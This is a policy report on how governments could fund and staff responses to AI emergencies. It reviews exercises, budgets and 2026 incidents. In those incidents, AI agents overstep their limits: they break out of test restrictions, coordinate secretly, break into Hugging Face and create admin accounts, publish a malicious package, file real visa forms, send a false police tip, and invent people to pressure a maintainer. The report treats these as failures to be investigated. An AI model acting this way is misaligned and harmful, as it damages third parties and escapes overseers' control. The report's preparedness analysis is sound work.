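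If the shutdown did lasting harm and scored 3 for externalities, it would fail the no-regret test but still pass the worst-case test, which doesn't count side effects. If instead the scenario's severity were only 2, the shutdown would pass the no-regret test and fail the worst-case test. Neither test uses the "deployable" answer, which shows whether the government has to prepare beforehand, as it does here.

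### What the pilot found

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. Two forms of coordination, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, scored at or near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start work on both before deciding how much weight to give the worst cases.

The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32 per cent, the highest share. Coordination seems to help almost everywhere but rarely ends a crisis by itself. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each type of crisis, which costs little, but that agency would still need some way to contain a deployed model.

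The raters thought a government could improvise more of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks than to loss of control or concentration of power, because it could draw on existing institutions. They put the gap between what a response needed and what a government could improvise at 38 per cent for biological attacks, 36 per cent for cyberattacks, 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. These figures are for a generally competent government. The gap may be wider in the United States because CISA has lost staff.

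Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 capabilities and found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of them. They conclude that a government with only some of the 12 may be no better off than one with none. If each of the 12 had a 95 per cent chance of working, and the chances were independent, all 12 would work only 54 per cent of the time (0.95 to the twelfth power). But treating the response as either a success or a failure probably exaggerates the problem, because a shutdown that reached most copies of a model, or reached them a day late, might still prevent a good deal of harm.

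All these results are provisional. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts. The design includes 32 scenarios, but the paper gives totals of 28 and 29. Even with 28, a full assessment would require five judgements for each of 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario (65 × 28).

A full assessment could help a finance ministry decide what an emergency fund or standby contract should buy. In the pilot, the only capabilities needed solely in existential scenarios were ways of containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. The assessment would still not show how large the fund should be, because the method ranks capabilities without estimating their cost, and Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers.

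### Four sets of advice on money, staff and authority

In 2024 Wasil and other policy researchers worked through three scenarios: an AI system that escapes its developer's control, the theft of a model's weights, and a published model that helps users make biological weapons. They worried that a warning might never reach anyone able to act on it, because a junior official might not know whom to tell and a senior one might not see why an AI system that speeds up AI research is a security threat.

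They therefore recommend a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, inspectors inside the leading companies and a federal office for AI emergency preparedness. The office could write response plans that state which events activate them and whom to call at AI and cloud companies.

A year later, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response and no agreement on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments work with developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that they consider mandatory incident reporting. Developers would prepare fast containment measures and rehearse how to escalate a warning. That makes sense for the first hour, when only the developer can act, but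 it relies on a company to raise an alarm that may damage its business.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends giving the federal AI testing centre $59.2 million a year. This would cover 100 staff ($34.2 million), contracts, grants, events and travel ($20 million), and computing ($5 million). IFP, another think tank, later estimated that the centre needed at least $84 million a year, compared with an operating budget of $15 million.

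The CNAS figure is probably too low to attract the people it is meant for. It is based on a salary of $190,000 plus 80 per cent for benefits and overheads, which comes to $342,000 per person. A salary of $500,000 would still be less than the median software engineer at an AI company earns. With the same 80 per cent added, 100 people at that salary would cost $90 million, and the whole budget would rise to about $115 million.

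CNAS proposes a working group, led by the White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy, to keep playbooks of the government's legal powers up to date. Regular updates matter because such plans can be neglected. The national plan for cyber incidents went eight years without a substantive revision.

CNAS also wants a board that can subpoena companies after an AI incident. An earlier board for cyber incidents had no such power and completed only three investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. That board's report on a 2023 breach at Microsoft took almost a year, so a new board would mainly help prepare for later incidents.

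Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers only catastrophic cases and divides them by cause. If many AI systems interact in unintended ways, he recommends circuit-breakers that stop them automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If one system deliberately resists control, he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, because the system may adapt to each one. Both approaches have three levels. For a system that resists control, the first is closer monitoring and isolation, the second is shutting down networks and computing power, and the third is cutting off electricity.

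The strongest measures could kill people who depend on powered medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in food, medicine and power supplies that could withstand a shutdown, which would also make leaders more willing to order one. He argues that circuit-breakers could be installed now with little political difficulty, while the harsher steps need authorisation rules at the level of national security. The framework's weakness is that it divides responses by cause. Responders would have to know whether a system was resisting them before they could choose between the two approaches, but the framework doesn't cover detection or verification.

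| Source | Money | Staff | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | No sum in its ten recommendations | Preparedness office, trained hotline staff, inspectors in companies | Clear agency roles; written triggers for plans |
| Somani and colleagues | No sum in its main recommendations | Regular training exercises at developers | Shared criteria for detection; possible mandatory reporting |
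| CNAS | $59.2 million a year | 100 people at the testing centre | White House working group; review board with subpoena power |
| Gruetzemacher | Investment in food, medicine and power supplies | More emphasis on automatic controls than on staff | Circuit-breakers; advance rules for authorising shutdowns |

None of the four makes an emergency fund one of its main recommendations. They concentrate on permanent capacity, plans and legal powers. O'Brien and colleagues propose a reserve corps, which comes closer to addressing how to find more help quickly. The four leave open who would pay for months of repairs at hospitals and small utilities.

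### Exercises with officials and companies

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented emergency as a facilitator gives them new information. On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first such exercise with industry on AI security incidents. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), more than 50 specialists spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and four allied countries sent observers.

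The exercise was mainly about sharing information and working together across organisations. Participants praised it in a CISA press release, where criticism would be unlikely. CISA put the lessons to use. In September 2024, it tested a draft playbook in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The final playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information with the agency but does not commit anyone to send help.

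RAND tried a far more extreme scenario in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which participants played the President's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories.

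The sessions had 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them from senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had 11 analysts and only one person with government experience. The results therefore only partly reflect how officials would behave.

In every session, participants' preferred response depended on who had launched the attack. They wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI system. They could hardly do both, so they asked for a much faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks.

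Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the incident, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps are good candidates for standby contracts because the government could order the work before investigators had established who was responsible, as it can after an oil spill.

Participants in the sessions wanted to shut down only the most dangerous connected machines, but they didn't know which machines those were or how the government would reach the companies that ran them. They also had no ranked list of vulnerable infrastructure. They wanted people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but many noted that most people with that skill work for private companies.

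Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so far. They thought this partly because, in the script, the agents were already worldwide by the second meeting. The exercise is not evidence that real agents could spread that far in a week.

The most recent of these exercises used a more familiar threat and a higher proportion of serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second part, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards.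 The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer but had no similar leverage over the new model.

Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of what its model could do. Acting against a company the state had funded also meant admitting a mistake. Agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide whom to help first. A fund would not have solved this, because officials would still have had to choose which hospital or water company got the first team.

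Participants found it more useful to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical advice than to issue broad warnings or say nothing. Such advice suits small utilities, which may not know what to do with a general alert about AI.

The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, describes 60-minute role-plays for individual organisations. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool used to judge whether a politically explosive video is fake. In-Q-Tel says few organisations are ready for AI failures. A role-play of this length can reveal that nobody has the authority to switch a system off, but it is too short to test whether staff could investigate what the system had done.

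### How far an invented crisis can guide spending

Exercises are good at showing which people, powers and information a government lacks. If nobody in the room knows how to reach a cloud company's duty manager, the fictional attack has revealed a real gap. A gap that appears in several sessions is stronger evidence. For example, the American and European groups both lacked a reliable, independent way to assess an AI model quickly.

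Scenario exercises cannot show how often the crises they depict will happen. An attack occurred in all four RAND sessions because the designers wrote it into the script. They also scripted the losses, so nobody can use the 26 fictional deaths to calculate what a faster response is worth. To set the size of a fund, a finance ministry would need data from real incidents, or at least experts' estimates with ranges that reflect their uncertainty.

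None of these exercises compared a group that had an emergency fund with one that did not. Organisers could do this cheaply by running one scenario with 20 groups and choosing ten by lot to have a signed standby contract and an official authorised to spend up to a set limit. The others would have to find money and a supplier under ordinary rules. Observers would record how long each group took to place a valid order, preferably with real procurement lawyers in the room. This would measure the time saved in making decisions, but not whether the contractor could do the work.

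### Britain's plans and the wider picture

In 2026 Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, led a cross-government assessment of all 23 national emergency response capabilities. The assessment included red-teaming for the first time. In June 2026, a separate government study, *AI Scenarios 2030*, described five possible futures.

Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody had been assigned to work out what each department would need in an AI crisis. The national risk register is a poor substitute for this work because it treats AI as a chronic risk, which builds up slowly, and not as a possible sudden emergency. The security assessment behind it also excludes emerging risks more than two years away. Every scenario in the pilot was compatible with at least two of the government's five futures, though most fitted a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow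 change.

China has gone further in writing AI into its emergency system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services, nine months after the first draft. The guide shows that officials have thought about procedures, but it does not show that a team would be available to respond.

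The same caution applies to the broadest comparison so far, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring AI risks. Only around 40 per cent had them for responding to incidents, coordinating help, restoring systems and learning lessons afterwards, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near-misses.

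Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, a group that scored better overall, so the figures probably overstate global readiness. A country with secret plans could be better prepared than it looks, and one with a well-written policy but no staff to carry it out could be less prepared.

Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had stable international arrangements for warning one another about AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. In the European exercises, officials needed help from other governments to deal with models that crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow to secure it during the crisis.

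## How the AI incidents of 2026 were handled

When AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, private companies did most of the work assigned to ministers in the exercises. No government is publicly known to have opened an emergency fund, used a standby contract or called up reserve staff for these incidents. Faster funding would have done little to shorten the longest delays, which came before anyone realised that an AI agent had done something wrong.

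### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had been violating their restrictions for two months before they broke into Hugging Face in July. Many were supposed to work offline and without contacting one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message that one agent left for others to 12 May, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders of the company's incident response in early July did not know about the agents' message board.

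On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders took the affected software offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Security testing resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

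By the *C*/*L* rule, a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million break-in would justify a pause that cost $100,000 in delayed research. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It already had the staff and the authority to stop the test, but the people deciding whether to do so lacked some of the information their colleagues had.

### Nine days to identify the attacker

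The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff closed the weaknesses, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

The attack may have been fading anyway, so it is hard to tell how much damage Hugging Face's response prevented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not explain.

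OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained control of part of the company's research systems. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident, had already done so.

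A government office that compared both companies' evidence might have made the connection sooner. OpenAI did not detect the latest activity until 19 July, so the office would have gained only about a day unless OpenAI had also reported its earlier alerts.

Stopping the agents took longer than identifying them. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories they had used to exchange messages. By 23 July the company had reportedly shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. An outside team with less knowledge of OpenAI's systems would probably have needed longer.

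The commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face's defenders were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work, according to a disclosure it first published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

By the time Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had told law enforcement. Forlini could not establish when the FBI learned of it, and the FBI declined to comment. The President's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). In a September letter to OpenAI, the Democratic congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not named any government body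 it had informed when it answered his questions. OpenAI may have informed one without saying so publicly.

### Three investigators and $400,000 of computing

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began an independent investigation at OpenAI's offices on 29 July. They had planned to stay two days but spent six on site, because OpenAI invited them back twice to answer their questions and give them more data.

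Three investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 very long transcripts of individual agents' actions. This was far too much for them to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The three investigators' time on site would have cost $108,000 at the $500 an hour and twelve-hour days assumed earlier. They also worked off site, so the full labour cost would have been higher, but computing may still have been the larger expense. A standby contract that paid only for analysts' hours would not have covered the full cost of this investigation.

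OpenAI set the period under review, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigators did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or how the company had responded. METR also acknowledges that it wanted to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced how it drafted the report. A government investigator with the power to demand records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

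### The Claude incidents that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The earliest had happened in April, at least 12 weeks before staff found it. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

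The models had instructions to find a hidden piece of information in what Anthropic told them was a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them online. In the most damaging of the three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

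The public repository's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. That was months faster than Anthropic's discovery of the earliest incident, and it required no emergency spending at the time. In the remaining case, an unreleased model stopped after concluding that its target was real. That it stopped was luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic later replayed parts of the case.

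In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious, according to the assessment it published in September.

That assessment also led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. A government that had allocated money and staff based on the July account might have sent network engineers to fix the set-up without examining the models.

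### A government laboratory's own incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their public release. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so in this case a government body was running the agents.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

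AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and they had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the people it had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm outside its tests.

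Among the 2026 cases, this is the best example of standing capacity working quickly. The team was already on duty, controlled the machines and did not need to find a contractor. But AISI had given the agents open internet access without real-time monitoring, so the activity lasted about three days before anyone noticed. An equally quick team would also have had less control over an attacker's machines than over its own. In October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

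METR agreed to investigate the Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks, and AISI said in August that it also intended to use METR. Within about two months, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government had all chosen the same small organisation as their outside reviewer. None of these reviews was an emergency call-out, so they could be queued, but victims of simultaneous attacks would need help immediately.

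### Visa forms and a false police tip

Some incidents needed very little emergency response. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

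Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay. A false crime report can waste officers' time or put an innocent person at risk, especially in the first few days, so a telephone call in July would have been more useful than any fund.

### Who responded and who paid

In the table, "not stated" marks details missing from the main published accounts, or from Hoefer's article in the case of the visa applications.

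| | Hugging Face break-in | Four Claude incidents | AISI test | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI's security team | Apparently Anthropic |
| Delay from the start | Hugging Face: four days at most; OpenAI: eight days | At least 12 weeks for the April activity and six months for January's | About three days | Not stated |
| Who stopped it | Hugging Face, though many runs had already ended | Nobody at Anthropic while it was happening; one model stopped itself | AISI | Not stated |
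| Who investigated | Both companies, security firms, METR and Redwood | Anthropic and its testing partner, then METR | AISI, with a METR review planned | Anthropic |
| When government learned | Law enforcement by 16 July; White House by 23 July | Not stated | AISI is part of government | By October |
| Who paid | OpenAI hired advisers and supplied METR's computing; full costs not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but AISI used its own staff | Not stated |
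| Public fund, standby contract or reserve | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The companies probably paid most of their own bills. Hugging Face had to bring in forensic specialists before it knew who had attacked it, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has said whether OpenAI reimbursed the cost. There is also no public figure for what the Claude incidents cost the organisations whose systems the models entered.

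Public money may still be necessary. Hugging Face has its own security staff and enough computing power to run a large AI model. A small hospital would have neither, and no hospital or water utility was among the known victims of these incidents. The attackers' owners were also wealthy, identifiable companies that were willing to cooperate, at least eventually.

### What investigators would lack in a criminal attack

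Most of these incidents began in tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often deployed agents will misbehave. The testing also made them easier to investigate, because the companies had records of what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. A criminal running a downloaded model would not hand over such records, so investigators might have only the traces left on victims' machines.

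There are few cases, and most of the evidence comes from the companies whose models caused the incidents. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed one. There may be other incidents that no company has found or disclosed. Casar asked OpenAI how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests, and says the company did not give a number.

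The dates are more reliable than the explanations, especially where two organisations recorded the same event. They show that detection took between a few days and several months. No public response team took part, so it is not possible to tell from them how much damage such a team would have prevented.

### Congress pays attention to CISA again

By 29 July, Republicans in Congress were trying to restore money and staff to CISA after voting to cut its funding. Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, links the reversal to the OpenAI incident. The attacks on Minnesota's water systems had come days earlier, and elections were approaching, so the incident may not have been the only cause.

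One of those Republicans, Andy Ogles, chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. On 31 July he and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter released by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They asked about the company's failure to detect the attack in real time and raised the problem of safeguards that stop defenders from using AI models.

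In September a bipartisan group led by Representative Josh Gottheimer proposed a $100 million programme at CISA, to run from 2027 to 2031. The programme would give operators of critical infrastructure free access to advanced AI models and technical help to find and fix weaknesses, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026). Small, rural, publicly owned and nonprofit operators would have priority. Gottheimer cited the attacks on water systems as the reason for the proposal, not the incidents at AI companies.

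The bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would have to appropriate it separately. Spread over five years, the $100 million comes to $20 million a year. If that were split evenly among the country's roughly 50,000 year-round water systems, each would get about $400 a year, and nothing would be left for hospitals or power companies. The unused federal cyber response fund may already hold about $100 million, though Gottheimer's programme would do more to prevent attacks.

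The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A successful case could make developers spend more on prevention, but any judgment would come long after the victims had to pay for their own response.

Criminal law may not help much. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the main US computer-crime law requires intent to access a computer without permission, and in many of these cases no human asked the agent to break in. The article covers a House Oversight hearing on 2 December, where Democrats promised investigations and new rules once the next Congress begins in January. Republicans first wanted to see where existing laws fell short. One witness, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, argued that people had designed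 the tests and supervised the agents, so the law could hold them responsible for carelessness in that work.

The proposals discussed at the hearing were mainly about security requirements, incident reporting and outside testing. Another witness, Nick Leiserson of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, called on Congress to "shore up our institutions" in his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026).

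This partly follows the familiar pattern of paying after the event. Politicians cut CISA when the threat seemed remote and took an interest in it again after a frightening month. But the new money would mostly go towards preparing for the next attack, whereas a disaster appropriation mainly repairs damage from the last one. If Congress provides the money and keeps providing it through quiet years, that will be better than seeking funds after each emergency. The Public Health Emergency Fund is nearly empty, which is a reason to doubt that Congress will do this automatically.

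### No confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's weights

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have involved stolen model weights. OpenAI's agents took credentials, private data and code from Hugging Face, and Anthropic says that no Claude model copied itself out in the three incidents it disclosed in July. No leading laboratory appears to have announced a theft of weights since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed cases. A company might not detect a theft, or might keep it secret, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen.

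The best-known leak happened without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. The Verge reported that March that somebody had posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, about a week after the offer. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded and shared them. In a smaller leak, a customer's employee released an older model from Mistral, a French developer, its chief executive said in January 2024.

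LLaMA's spread is weak evidence of how much damage a leak would do today, because the model was far less capable than current ones and Meta had already given copies to many outsiders. In July 2023 Meta released its successor for almost anyone to download. Nobody needed an emergency fund to deal with the consequences, but planners cannot assume the same would be true of a stolen model that can break into hospital computer systems.

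## Testing the mechanisms against a weight leak and an agent attack

Companies handled the incidents of 2026 themselves, so nobody knows how public funds, standby contracts or reserve staff would perform in an AI incident. Two hypothetical cases can still show when help from each would arrive. Both are set in the United States and last 90 days. They assume, optimistically, that the government has already set up every mechanism and that each works as designed. As before, specialists cost $500 an hour and work twelve-hour days.

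### Case A: stolen weights surface abroad

A thief copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model from a developer's data centre. An alarm sounds at hour 0, just after the transfer ends. On day 5 the files appear on a website hosted abroad.

In the first hour, about five of the developer's security staff cut off the thief's access and save the logs. The developer pays for this, and no outside help can arrive in time. Over the rest of the first day, ten forensic analysts trace what was taken and how, for $60,000. A large developer will have its own firm on retainer, so a government retainer would add little. But the government needs two or three permanent officials who can take the developer's call and understand what the theft means.

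From day 2 to day 7, officials need to learn what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards. Fifteen testers would cost $540,000 for the six days, and computing might add $1 million. A discretionary fund could pay for the computing at once, but cleared testers are harder to find. The permanent testing team could start on day 2. Reservists whom the government had already appointed and cleared could join within days, but new recruits would arrive months too late.

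When the files surface, government lawyers and diplomats ask the host to remove them. This costs little, and more money wouldn't help if the host refuses or people have already downloaded copies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A shutdown order under the act would affect only the developer's own copy, not the leaked ones.

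By day 10, testers have found that the model can exploit a flaw in software used by 2,000 small hospitals and utilities. Helping each one install a patch takes four hours, and helping all of them costs $4 million. Crews hired through an IDIQ order could take up to two months to arrive. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that attackers now exploit a flaw roughly ten hours after its disclosure. Retained specialists would therefore have to start with the most exposed organisations, and the IDIQ crews could finish the rest by day 90.

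A parametric payout suits this case poorly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that no AI-specific trigger metric exists yet. A theft does offer one possible metric, because an independent agent could check the published files against a digital fingerprint that the developer had filed beforehand. But a thief who kept the files private or altered them slightly would never set off the trigger. Contingent credit is unnecessary, since the public bill is only about $5.5 million plus officials' salaries.

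### Case B: agents attack 200 hospitals and utilities

In the agent attack scenario, criminals use AI agents to break into 60 small hospitals and 140 water and power utilities in one night, through a flaw in the remote-access software they all use. CSIS reports that in July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented the first ransomware operation in which an agent did everything except choose the target. If criminals no longer have to pay a team of hackers, small organisations become profitable targets.

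At hour 0, whoever is on shift disconnects machines and switches to paper records or manual pumps. The first outside help may come from an insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company with cyber insurance can call a 24-hour hotline, and the insurer then brings in lawyers and forensic firms on terms agreed beforehand. Victims without a policy have no hotline to call, and even insured victims may have to wait if dozens of others need the same firm.

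Suppose officials recognise the pattern at hour 12. A duty officer uses the discretionary fund to call out forty retained specialists, who start work remotely that day. Finding out what the agents reached takes 20 hours per victim, or 4,000 hours for all 200 victims. The specialists can work a combined 480 hours a day, so the last victim waits until about day 9. Finishing in two days would take 167 specialists. The work costs $2 million either way, so the delay comes from a shortage of specialists rather than money.

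Hospitals that can't bill for treatment need cash in the first week. Advancing $250,000 to each of the 60 hospitals would take $15 million, and a discretionary fund could send the money within days if it already had their bank details. A parametric policy could pay once 50 hospitals had gone offline, which officials might confirm by day 3. But Jamaica's hurricane bond allowed nearly five weeks for payment, and if the threshold were 75 hospitals, these 60 would receive nothing.

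Reservists appointed in advance could join by the end of the week, if their employers released them. IDIQ crews would arrive too late to investigate, but in time to help rebuild networks at the 50 worst-hit organisations. From day 30 to day 90, victims mainly need money for equipment and lost income, and ordinary insurance claims help provide it. Contingent credit would help a country that struggles to borrow after a crisis, but the US government doesn't have that problem.

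| Mechanism | Case A: weight leak | Case B: agent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary fund | Fits in part: buys computing and patching, but the first tasks need people and legal powers | Fits: pays for the call-out on day 1 and cash advances in week 1 |
| Parametric payout | Does not fit: there may be no measurable loss, and a secret theft sets off no trigger | Fits in part: outages can be counted, but payment may take weeks |
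| Contingent credit | Does not fit: the bill is too small | Fits in part: helps governments with poor access to loans, during recovery |
| Retainer | Fits in part: the developer has its own forensic firm, but small organisations need help with patches | Fits: starts on day 1, if the firm has not promised the same people to others |
| IDIQ order | Fits in part: too late for urgent patching, useful for the rest | Fits in part: too late to investigate, useful for rebuilding |
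| Reserve | Fits in part: adds testers within days, if already cleared | Fits in part: employers may keep their own staff |
| Permanent team | Fits: takes the call, tests the model and issues warnings | Fits in part: directs the response but cannot serve 200 victims |
| Victims' cyber insurance | Does not fit: most future victims have not yet suffered a loss | Fits in part: helps policyholders from the first hours |

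### Why insurance can also help early

In case B, small discretionary funds and retainers suit the first days, as long as the specialists are actually available. In case A they mostly don't, because the developer can pay for its own forensic work and the government is short of cleared testers and officials who can interpret the warning. A permanent team therefore does more in the first week of case A than a fund. Insurance and large credit seem better suited to recovery.

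Insurance can also pay out earlier than this division suggests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurers responded to the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania. Coverage was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. The same insurance also paid compensation, but much more slowly, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Large-scale credit is still mainly useful for recovery, and mainly in countries that cannot borrow cheaply when they need to.

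### An illustrative budget for case B

This budget covers the public response over 90 days and leaves out ransoms, lawsuits and most lost income. All its quantities and unit costs are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First investigation | 200 victims × 20 hours × $500 | $2.0 million |
| Rebuilding the worst-hit networks | 50 victims × 200 hours × $500 | $5.0 million |
| Replacement equipment | 200 victims × $20,000 | $4.0 million |
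| Cash advances | 60 hospitals × $250,000 | $15.0 million |
| Patching others with the same flaw | 2,000 organisations × 4 hours × $500 | $4.0 million |
| Computing for log analysis | Lump sum | $1.0 million |
| Officials | 20 people × 90 days × $1,000 | $1.8 million |
| Total | | $32.8 million |

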